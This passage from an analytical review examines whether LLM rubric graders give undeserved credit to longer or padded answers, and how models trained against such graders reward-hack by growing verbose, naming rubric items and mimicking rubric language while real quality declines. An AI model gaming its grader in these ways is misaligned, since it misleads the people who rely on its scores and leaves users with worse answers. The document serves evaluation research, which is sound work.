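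The check on the grader also leaves open whether grading errors produced part of the gain. Three physicians judged 1,296 criteria for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to laboratory scenarios, and the grader matched their majority on 94.5%, which leaves about 71 errors. The published agreement figures don't separate false positives from false negatives, or short answers from long ones. If most of the errors were false positives and were concentrated in the longest answers, they could account for a good part of the gain.

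The team also used the experiment to adjust the scores of all ten models. They averaged the four slopes to get 0.0575 per 1,000 characters (0.058 in their rounding) and applied this formula to each answer:

adjusted score = score − 0.0575 × (length − reference length) ÷ 1,000

The reference length is the median for each type of scenario, which is 1,151 characters for standardized scenarios and 1,730 for laboratory ones. Answers longer than the reference lose points, and shorter ones gain points. Scores cannot fall below zero, and answers with a safety-critical error stay at zero. The approach draws on the length adjustment in the HealthBench Professional benchmark.

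| Model | Mean length, standardized | Score before → after | Mean length, laboratory | Score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 1,173 | 0.658 → 0.658 | 1,467 | 0.374 → 0.386 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2,181 | 0.453 → 0.407 | 2,503 | 0.252 → 0.215 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,655 | 0.448 → 0.426 | 2,059 | 0.213 → 0.197 |
| Kimi-K3 | 933 | 0.442 → 0.456 | 1,448 | 0.345 → 0.358 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,291 | 0.378 → 0.376 | 2,301 | 0.226 → 0.202 |
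| GPT-5.6-sol | 749 | 0.374 → 0.398 | 1,217 | 0.313 → 0.341 |
| OpenEvidence | 1,488 | 0.363 → 0.352 | 2,178 | 0.447 → 0.424 |
| GLM-5.3 | 880 | 0.322 → 0.338 | 1,431 | 0.328 → 0.344 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 676 | 0.318 → 0.346 | 1,816 | 0.253 → 0.248 |
| Spark X2 | 1,320 | 0.292 → 0.288 | 1,586 | 0.182 → 0.189 |

The ranking on laboratory scenarios doesn't change. On standardized scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro drops from second to fourth, and Kimi-K3, whose answers are less than half as long, moves into second. Those two models started only 0.011 apart, so a slope about a fifth as large would have swapped them. Differences that small between models mean little unless their answers are about equally long.

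The correction is similar in size to the one in DistressBench. When an answer of median length doubles, the correction lowers its score by 0.066 on standardized scenarios and 0.10 on laboratory ones, compared with roughly 0.09 in DistressBench. Both corrections also remove some credit for added content.

The formula has odd effects at the bottom of the scale. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro's standardized answers exceed the reference length by about 1,030 characters, which should lower the score by 0.059, but it falls by only 0.046 because scores at or near zero can fall little or not at all. A one-line answer to a laboratory scenario would get nearly 0.10, about half of Spark X2's average, even if it met no criteria, as long as it avoided the listed errors. Zhao and colleagues call the adjusted scores a sensitivity analysis and say that they do not remove the influence of length. That seems right, especially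 because the slopes come from two models and one slope is nearly twice another.

### Repeated and irrelevant text

In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested whether a grader rewards length alone by pasting a second copy of an answer below the first. The answers came from a test of personal and professional skills, which describes a situation, such as two friends who clash while leading a group project, and asks students how they would deal with it. Language models from the GPT-5 family first judge which relevant features a response shows, and then a regression turns those judgments into a score from 1 to 5. This is closer to rubric grading than a pairwise comparison is, but the study reports only the final scores.

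The researchers took 545 responses by 318 students, chosen to cover the whole range of scores, and scored each one again after adding one of four kinds of text:

| Text added to every response | Mean words | Mean score | Effect size d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | – |
| A copy of the response | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 (−0.33 to −0.16) |
| A sentence naming the skill that the question tests | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.07) |
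| A sentence rephrasing the situation | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.09) |
| A stock sentence about being respectful | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.24) |

The effect size, Cohen's d, is roughly the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Repeating the response lowered the score by 0.29 points on average. Walsh and Ivan attribute the drop to a loss of clarity, a plausible explanation that they didn't test.

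The same trick raised scores in some older systems. Walsh and Ivan cite a test by Ravindran and Choi in which it added 0.93, on a scale from 1 to 6, to the scores from a transformer-based essay scorer that didn't use a language model as a judge. Early pairwise judges such as GPT-3.5 had the problem too, although GPT-4 mostly resisted. The weakness appears to have gone, at least in the systems tested. It would also be strange in a rubric grader, because repeating the haemophilia answer doesn't supply a dose that the answer left out.

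Irrelevant text is harder to spot than repeated text because it doesn't duplicate anything already in the answer. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu tested its effect using the benchmarks HealthBench and WildBench, the latter of which covers general user questions. They damaged answers by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences at random or adding irrelevant ones, and measured how the score changed as the share of affected sentences grew.

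Reversing the meaning of sentences made scores fall sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. The reversed sentences were about as long as the originals and used nearly the same words, so the answers would have kept most of their points if graders mostly rewarded length or the right vocabulary.

Irrelevant additions had a much weaker effect, and often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by 25%. A plain-language summary of *RubricRobustness* describes this as a blind spot, because a trustworthy grader should lower its score whenever someone damages an answer.

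When a criterion requires an answer to mention fluid resuscitation, and it does, the correct verdict is "met" even if someone has added ten sentences about gardening. A grader that changed its verdict because of the added text would be making an error. If the rubric has no criterion for irrelevant content, the score should stay the same, and the lack of a penalty is a fault in the rubric rather than in the grader.

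Irrelevant text could have lowered the HealthBench scores in two ways. Some of the benchmark's penalty criteria may cover irrelevant or excessive text, and those deductions would be correct. The grader may also have missed required statements among the additions. The average score doesn't show how much each contributed, and it could hide some false positives if the losses outweighed them. Still, the average fell, so adding irrelevant text looks like a poor way to gain points.

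### Filler that stays on the topic

A more realistic kind of padding discusses the right subject without adding anything useful. In Walsh and Ivan's experiment, rephrasing the situation made responses 77% longer and changed the average score by 0.01. Naming the skill under test also had no effect, even though the system could see from it exactly what to look for. These two results are evidence against the suggestion in an earlier section that a long answer might gain credit merely by touching on the right topic.

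*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports less reassuring results from pairwise comparisons. Soumik used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 50 "expansion pairs", each with a base answer (64 words on average) and a longer version (178 words on average) that was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. Since the content was meant to be the same, an unbiased judge should declare a tie. The expansion bias is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer text minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1.

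A judge might choose longer answers because they are more complete. Soumik therefore added 25 "truncation pairs", in which a full answer of about 485 words is compared with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The full answer is the better one in these pairs, so accuracy is how often the judge chose it.

| Judge | Expansion bias | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
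| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

These results are for a plain prompt, and a different prompt can change them. For example, GPT-4o's bias rose to +0.26 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

A judge that always picked the longer text would score +1 on the expansion pairs and 1.00 on the truncation pairs, so high truncation accuracy is not evidence against a length bias. It is more informative for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, because it shows that a general preference for short answers doesn't explain why they avoided the expansions.

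With only 50 pairs, the standard error of the bias could be as large as 0.14. The results for Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's is borderline, and neither GPT-4o nor Claude Sonnet 4 can be distinguished from neutral. (One passage in the paper claims that every model preferred the shorter text, which its own table contradicts.)

In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the base. Soumik kept these pairs and counted a choice of the base as a preference for length. The base was the longer answer in those pairs, but choosing it doesn't show a preference for padding. The expansions also probably had some value. Ten of the questions asked for creative writing, where a longer piece can be better without adding facts, and a 64-word answer to a coding question may well need more explanation. Nobody asked people which version they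 preferred.

The main limitation for rubric grading is that the verdicts are pairwise. Choosing the longer of two equal answers may just be a way to avoid a tie, which a rubric grader doesn't need to do. If a criterion asks for a dose, an elaborated answer that omits it still fails. Soumik's results show that some models fail to discount filler when they compare answers, but not that the same models would pass an unmet criterion. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for current graders.

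In Walsh and Ivan's experiment, adding the 12-word stock sentence "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" raised the average score by 0.17, while adding 42 words that rephrased the situation raised it by 0.01. Length doesn't explain the difference. Unlike both kinds of filler, the stock sentence claims a quality that the test rewards, and the system gave some credit for the claim.

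Whether that credit is an error depends on the criterion. The sentence meets a criterion that requires the student to mention treating others with respect, but not one that requires the student to show how, so a verdict of "met" on the second is a false positive. Walsh and Ivan say that the sentence contains meaningful information but is typical of phrases that test takers memorize.

The stock sentence probably helped weak responses most, since the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.17 to 1.02 when every response contained it. Some narrowing would occur even without an effect, because the researchers had chosen responses evenly across the range of scores, and extreme scores tend to move towards the middle on a second scoring. This probably explains only a small part of the fall, since the standard deviation fell only to 1.15 and 1.14 with the two additions that had no effect. The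 remaining narrowing fits the pattern described earlier, in which an answer that already meets most criteria has little to gain from undeserved credit.

Two further tests by the same researchers support the view that the system responds to meaning. In the first, they had GPT-5 mini reword each response for different reading levels. One set with more complex words averaged 48.9 words, about five fewer than the originals, but scored 0.11 higher. In the second, they paired responses with the wrong question. The responses' average score fell to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it tested the same one. A response that shows collaboration can evidently earn some credit for it without addressing the situation in the question.

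These results come from one scoring system, and Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test. The responses were also very short. A grader is less likely to lose track of what a 54-word response says than of a long report, so the results may be too optimistic for the longer answers that chatbots write.

### Filler written to match the rubric

The strongest test uses filler designed to look like what the rubric rewards. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with 1,056 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. GPT-4o-mini edited the worse answer in each pair, using the rubric's criteria as a guide. For open questions, it had to add one or two true but trivial facts, generic remarks such as "This is complex", and phrases like "research suggests", and to restate the question as if this were an insight. It had to leave the factual errors, gaps and poor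 organization in place and avoid making any real improvement.

Six graders then scored every answer, once without a rubric and once with it. Li and colleagues measured how often the better answer scored higher by more than half a point, so a worse answer that merely drew level also counts against the grader. The percentages before and after the edits were:

| Grader | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
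|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.1 → 65.0 | 66.9 → 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2 → 67.2 | 69.8 → 66.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5 → 63.6 | 70.8 → 63.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.6 → 68.7 | 70.3 → 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 → 71.5 | 72.7 → 69.3 |
| o4-mini | 73.6 → 71.3 | 74.2 → 71.1 |

Editing the answers lowered the graders' accuracy by an average of 1.9 percentage points without the rubric and 3.9 with it, and all six graders lost more accuracy with the rubric. A rubric lists what the grader should look for, so filler that imitates those things is more likely to fool the grader. Most graders were more accurate with the rubric than without it on the original answers, but all six were slightly less accurate with it on the edited ones.

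An average fall of four points is modest. GPT-4o-mini fell furthest, by more than seven points, but it also wrote the edits, so part of its fall may come from favouring its own wording. The edits were also small, because the instructions allowed at most three substantive changes and five cosmetic ones and required the model to keep more than 80% of the original flaws. Training a model against the rubric could produce much more thorough imitation.

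The rubrics also used broad criteria that an answer can appear to meet without meeting them. The rubric for open questions gives 45% of its weight to factual accuracy, 20% each to completeness and clarity, and the rest to style and originality. A generic remark can make an answer seem more complete to a grader forming an overall impression, but it seems unlikely to persuade a grader that the answer recommends a specific dose.

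Li and colleagues tried more targeted edits on 400 harder samples, and these results differ by task. They counted an edit as successful if it raised the score by at least 0.5 in creative writing or 10 in role-play. "Loophole" edits exploit qualities that the rubric doesn't cover. "Entanglement" edits exploit graders' tendency to give an answer similar marks on every dimension, so that a strength in one raises the marks for the others. The table gives success rates, with the rate for unedited samples as a baseline.

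| Grader | Writing: unedited | Writing: loophole | Writing: entanglement | Role-play: unedited | Role-play: loophole | Role-play: entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 15% | 19% | 15% | 16% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 27% | 29% | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 15% | 22% | 4% | 2% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% | 29% | 38% | 15% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 18% | 34% | 13% | 25% | 21% |

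Up to 19% of unedited samples also crossed the threshold, so the results for loophole edits need to be compared with those for no edit. In writing, loophole edits succeeded 8 to 12 percentage points more often than no edit. In role-play, they made almost no difference for the first three graders but raised the success rate by 12 and 15 points for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The paper calls the role-play effect negligible, but that is true only for the first three graders.

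Role-play rubrics deduct points for specific faults, while writing rubrics ask for a more general judgment. Li and colleagues think this is why role-play was harder to exploit. They couldn't find a single weakness to exploit across all role-play scenarios and had to tailor the loophole edits to each one. The two tasks also differ in subject, scale and threshold, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics, but it supports the idea that precise criteria make undeserved credit harder to get.

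These experiments don't isolate the effect of length. The edits to open questions mix filler with synonyms and transition words, and a grader could respond to any of them. In mathematics, where there was no rubric, some flawed proofs were rewritten in the style of the official solution. In 27% to 55% of cases, graders then missed an error they had previously located, compared with 8% to 27% for unedited proofs. The rewrites changed the presentation but kept every error in its original step, which suggests that resemblance to a good answer can mislead a grader without any padding.

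A related experiment suggests how padding could help an answer with many faults. Li and colleagues planted up to 20 faults in role-play dialogues and counted how many the graders found. When a grader checked all dimensions at once, it found at most about 15, even when there were more. Checking one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the graders then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none. Most atomic rubrics are closer to the second arrangement, since the grader sees one criterion at a time.

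### Which additions raise a criterion's verdict

Adding text can therefore lower a score, leave it alone or raise it, depending on what the text contains.

| Added text | What happened | Likely effect on a criterion that rewards content |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Average score fell by 0.29 on a scale from 1 to 5 (Walsh and Ivan) | None, or a few missed statements |
| Irrelevant text | Score fell slowly as the share of irrelevant sentences grew (Sharma and colleagues) | None, or a few missed statements |
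| On-topic filler that restates the question | Average score changed by 0.02 or less (Walsh and Ivan) | Little or none |
| On-topic filler that imitates what the rubric rewards | Average score rose by 0.17 (Walsh and Ivan); accuracy fell by 2.5 to 7.3 points (Li and colleagues) | More false positives, mainly on broad criteria |
| New relevant content | Score rose by 0.042 to 0.079 per 1,000 characters, with length and content mixed (Zhao and colleagues) | More criteria met, and deservedly |

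The last column is an inference. Zhao and colleagues, Walsh and Ivan, Sharma and colleagues, and Li and colleagues report how length affects whole scores or measures derived from them, although Zhao and colleagues' grader gives a verdict on each criterion. Soumik's results are choices between two answers. A total can stay the same while some verdicts change to "met" and others to "not met", so results near zero don't prove that no verdict changed.

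With that caution, graders appear more likely to judge a criterion met when an answer adds new relevant content or filler that imitates the rubric, but not when it is merely longer. False positives caused by length are harder to detect than they would be if graders simply preferred long answers, because the filler that works is also the kind that most resembles real content. In the haemophilia case, a sentence saying that the dose of clotting factor should follow specialist guidance and suit the patient's weight gives no dose, but it would be more likely to earn the 8 points for a specific dose than a page of irrelevant history.

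Long answers from real models probably contain a good deal of such text. A model that writes 700 words about a medical problem rarely repeats itself word for word or changes the subject. It adds general advice, some of which meets further criteria and some of which only sounds as if it does. The results on repetition and irrelevant text are therefore encouraging, but weak evidence of how graders treat the longer answers that developers need to grade.

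An experiment on single verdicts could be fairly small. Researchers would start with criteria that people have confirmed as unmet, add the same length of each kind of text to the answers, and count how many verdicts change to "met". As a control, they would grade an unedited copy of each answer a second time. Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 10% would take about 430 unmet criteria in each condition (with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level). HealthBench has about ten criteria per conversation, so if answers miss half of them, about 90 answers would be enough. Errors within one answer tend to be correlated, so a few hundred answers would be safer.

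## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric grader

Reinforcement learning automates the search for ways to lengthen an answer, which people chose in the experiments above. The model in training writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores each one against the rubric, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the usual reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. The algorithm uses only that sum, so wrongly marking a criterion as met raises the reward as much as correctly marking it as met.

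Many of these algorithms compare each answer only with the others to the same prompt, so leniency has no effect if it benefits every answer equally, but it matters if some answers benefit more than others. Suppose sixteen answers each leave six criteria unmet, and the grader wrongly passes 5% of unmet criteria. About four of the sixteen will get at least one undeserved point, and training will favour those four. The effects of random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts, but errors that are more common in longer answers keep pushing the model towards length, as do the points that longer answers deserve.

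A model is reward hacking when it raises its reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. Shan and Shao list "verbosity exploitation" as one type, in which the model writes long answers with little substance to seem complete. They present the broader category as their own synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding, so the details of particular training runs matter.

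### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on medical and science questions with ready-made rubrics. For each subject, they ran the training twice with the same settings, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers against the same criteria. Because the panel's verdicts were not used in training, they show how much of the reward other graders would confirm.

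Before training, the team compared both graders with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 prompts per subject. The errors are shares of all verdicts:

| Grader | Medicine: false positives | Medicine: false negatives | Science: false positives | Science: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

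A rate of 10.3% is high given that the panel judged the untrained model to have met only about a quarter of the medical criteria. By a rough calculation, false positives made up more than a third of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met, and a little under a fifth of those that GPT-OSS-120B marked as met.

To follow the errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model every 25 steps on 300 prompts per subject. They looked at the criteria that the grader now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

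exploitation rate = (points of new credits that the whole panel rejects) ÷ (points of all new credits)

| Run | Exploitation rate | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 4.1 times |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 63% → 75% | 2.4 times |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | between 19% and 28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

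In medicine, the starting rate of 39% is close to GPT-4o-mini's share of wrong credits before training, and GPT-OSS-120B's 15% to 21% is close to its own share. Ordinary grading errors could produce both figures even if the model had not learned to exploit anything. The rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence of exploitation.

The exploitation rate is a ratio, so it can rise because the grader makes more errors or because the model makes fewer real improvements. Both seem to have happened. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the grader's score kept rising. The later gains in reward therefore came from verdicts that the panel as a whole did not confirm.

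The same model's HealthBench score followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and falling to 0.277 by step 450. Training against the weak grader produced a real improvement at first, but the model later lost about a fifth of it. (The paper's text puts the loss at a quarter, which doesn't match its table.) The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

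The panel is a better reference for the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, than for the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the panel's unanimous verdicts and GPT-OSS-120B both scored a macro-F1 of about 80 out of 100, while GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. When GPT-4o-mini and the panel disagree, the panel is therefore more likely to be right. When GPT-OSS-120B and the panel disagree, it's much less clear which is wrong, so some of the 15% to 28% may be correct verdicts. The team also trained each combination only once, so small differences between runs could be due to chance.

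### How a long answer could attract more false positives

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 of these wrong credits from the four runs and had a language model describe what the grader had failed to check in each one. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. One criterion in their data requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The answers in the last column are invented examples of how each error could occur with that criterion.

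| Type of failure | Share | The grader's error | An answer that could wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Accepts part of a requirement that has several parts | Compares plasma with red cell mass but never mentions dilution |
| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Credits something the answer leaves unstated | Says that the blood becomes more dilute but never compares plasma with red cells |
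| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | Accepts a related idea, or merely the right topic | Says that total blood volume rises |

An answer is unlikely to pass this criterion by any of these routes unless it mentions blood, and a paragraph on how blood changes in pregnancy could let it pass by all of them. These examples fit the earlier conjecture that extra text gives a grader more chances to make errors. Because each rubric has about 26 criteria, training could teach the model to mention as many subjects as possible. This is an inference from the types of error, and the paper doesn't test it.

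The differences between the four runs give it mixed support. In both subjects, answers grew more with the weaker grader, as one would expect if undeserved credit made length more profitable. But GPT-4o-mini had nearly twice as high a false-positive rate in science as in medicine, and answers lengthened less in science. (The medical answers may have been close to their limit. If they started at about 2,100 characters, fourfold growth would bring them to roughly 2,000 tokens, the longest response that the training allowed.)

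The mix of errors barely changed during training, although answers became up to four times as long. If length produced false positives mainly through passing mentions, the share of errors where the answer was merely on the right topic should have grown. Length could still have increased every type of error in the same proportion.

In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, answers nearly tripled in length without any upward trend in the exploitation rate, so a large increase in length doesn't have to make new credits less reliable. The number of false positives may still have grown, because the grader was marking more criteria as met overall.

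Mahmoud and colleagues report how much answer length grew in each run and, separately, how length correlates with the share of criteria an answer satisfies. They don't relate length directly to false positives or compare exploitation rates for short and long answers to the same prompt, though their answers and verdicts should allow that comparison.

### Preferred with the rubric, rejected without it

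In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, which had the lowest exploitation rate, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The panel agreed that the longer answers satisfied more of the rubric, with the share rising from 29.2% to 42.7% by weight. The panel's models preferred the trained model to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the two without it.

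Mahmoud and colleagues also had the judges rate both models' answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

False positives by the training grader can't explain this reversal well, because the same judges preferred the trained model with the rubric and rejected it without one. The reversal is consistent with the rubric leaving out the drawbacks of longer answers. The trained model covered more of what the rubric lists, but its answers were also longer, less focused and apparently less accurate, and the rubric gave little weight to those faults.

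However, the comparison without the rubric wasn't neutral about length. The prompt told judges to rate conciseness separately and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. If it had only asked them to pick the better answer, they might have favoured the trained model more often, since GPT-4 preferred detailed answers in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The prompt is less likely to explain the fall in factual correctness, but no medical expert checked that decline.

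The reversal is also weaker on HealthBench, where the trained model's answers became 1.7 times as long. Excluding ties, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 57%. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The smaller growth in length could explain the weaker reversal, but so could the greater weight HealthBench gives to criteria about faults.

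Grader errors and omissions in the rubric can also combine to make a model worse. In medicine, the overall rating given without the rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 after training with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, therefore prevented more than half of the decline in each subject, but only a different reward could remove the rest.

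### A fourfold increase in length

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal and tests more directly whether length causes it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions against a weighted sum of verdicts from a grader model, Doubao-mini. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the answers on two measures. "Rubric coverage" is the HealthBench score under the criteria for each question, which is based on the grader's verdicts and not on a checked count of criteria met. "Appropriateness" is the score on a separate set of physician-consensus criteria that the training didn't use.

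Averaged over three runs, rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700.

One test prompt is just "My baby has a fever." The trained model's reply was 10,890 characters long, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged that it failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion is that an emergency referral shouldn't be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The appropriateness score therefore penalizes length in a way that the training rubrics mostly did not, which directly accounts for part of the fall in that score.

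To test whether length was the cause, the researchers halved the maximum response length during training. They also tried three strengths of KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the untrained model.

| Training | Mean length (characters) | Rubric coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of verdicts | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with half the length limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
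| Same, with weak KL penalty (0.005) | 12,700 | 28.8 | 25.8 |
| Same, with medium KL penalty (0.01) | 12,300 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Same, with strong KL penalty (0.04) | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |

Cutting the answers by 42%, from 11,700 characters to 6,800, raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. The paper concludes that length is the vehicle of the collapse and not its cause. But even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the control leaves open whether growing from 3,000 characters to 6,800 did the harm. If the emergency referral already comes after a full page of advice, removing a second page may make little difference.

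The run with the strong KL penalty is consistent with that suspicion, because length and appropriateness both returned most of the way to their original levels. It can't settle the question, since the penalty limits every kind of change and most of the gain in coverage disappeared too. However, the researchers also trained models with the criteria grouped instead of scored one by one. Those models wrote answers of around 10,000 characters and reached an appropriateness of about 35 to 37, so something other than length makes a difference of around ten points among very long answers.

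Fine-tuning the model on example answers, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the rubric data alone doesn't cause the fall. Appropriateness fell when training let the model search for any answer that raised the summed rubric score. In a repeat of the main experiment, scored on 300 prompts, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

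### How much of the gain depends on the grader

The researchers also scored the answers with Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training grader. Its scores showed a 17.7-point gain in rubric coverage and an 8.2-point loss in appropriateness, compared with a 5.5-point gain and a 28.1-point loss under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both changes were in the same direction under the two graders, but the results were much more favorable under the one related to the training grader.

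The difference also appears in single verdicts. On the physicians' criteria, Doubao-lite gave a pass where DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a fail in 27.5% of cases for the untrained model and in 44.1% to 46.2% for the trained models. This is unusually close to the missing measurement, because it shows the gap between a lenient and a strict grader widening on single criteria as answers become four times as long.

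Some of those cases may not be false positives. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 score), and it could be too harsh on long answers. The trained answers also differ from the untrained ones in more than length. They presumably contain more of the kinds of text that the training grader credits, since the training selected for them.

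*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that halving the length limit lowered coverage by 2.9 points under Doubao-lite and 1.7 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro over all three runs. In one of those runs the gap was wider, with losses of 2.8 and 0.7 points. The larger loss under Doubao-lite isn't convincing evidence that it favors length more, because its scores also moved about three times as far during training.

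### Which added text raises the reward

A reward can be tested before anyone trains a model on it. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts in ways that resembled what the trained models did, and recorded how the reward changed. The figures are points out of 100:

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that no criterion asks for | +22.7 |
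| Name an item from the rubric without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

The paraphrase is a control because it keeps the meaning and so should barely change the reward. Naming an item clearly raised the reward (95% interval 5.9 to 8.7), while naming the topic didn't. Both edits add text, so if the grader simply credited longer answers, both should have raised the reward, unless the edits differed a lot in length. This is evidence that length alone doesn't raise scores, and it matches Walsh and Ivan's finding that a sentence naming the skill under test earned no credit.

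Whether the 7.3 points are undeserved depends on how the criteria are worded, as with Walsh and Ivan's stock sentence. The gain may include both correct verdicts on undemanding criteria and false positives on demanding ones.

The paper interprets these results as showing that the model is rewarded for recognisable terms and not for substance. Its own figures contradict the claim about substance, because adding substance raised the score three times as much as naming an item. If no criterion required the added material, a perfect grader would have given it no credit. Some of the material may have met criteria by accident, which is quite likely when a medical rubric has about thirty criteria and the untrained answers miss most of them. The grader may also have given credit by mistake. A second grading by a stronger panel would show how much of the 22.7-point gain came from each, and it might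 be the most useful small addition to this study.

The position of the added material made little difference to the reward. In a small follow-up, the researchers either appended the same material to the end of the answer or worked it into the text. On the 35 medical items where the two versions were similar in length, the reward rose by 41.4 points for the appended version and 40.3 for the integrated one. The additions typically lengthened an answer by well over half.

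The gains from naming an item were smaller in other subjects: 2.4 points in general dialogue, 1.3 in writing (not distinguishable from zero) and −0.8 in science. The science rubrics include criteria such as deriving a particular energy threshold, and 195 of the 300 naming edits there left the reward unchanged. Specific criteria again seem to make undeserved credit harder to get. Adding substance still raised the reward in every subject, by 10.8 to 22.7 points, so a model could gain by writing more even where naming items gained nothing.

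The bottom two rows of the table show edits that made the response worse. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by less than one point, because it is one criterion among many. Recommending an unnecessary risky test did not lower it at all. A model trained on this reward can therefore gain a lot by adding material, with very little penalty if the material is wrong.

### When training shortened the answers

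Training against a rubric doesn't always produce longer answers. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, condensed the physicians' criteria for one part of HealthBench into 29 general ones. For each prompt, a language model picks out the relevant criteria, about eleven on average. The reward adds a point for each desirable criterion that the answer meets, subtracts one for each fault, and divides by the number of criteria. The team compared this with two other rewards:

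| Reward used in training | Mean answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 683 |
| Five fixed, general criteria | 601 |
| Physicians' own rubric for each prompt | 425 |
| Health-SCORE | 364 |

The shorter answers also scored higher under the physicians' rubrics. The 8-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues trained with Health-SCORE scored 0.345, compared with 0.278 for a baseline with one generic criterion.

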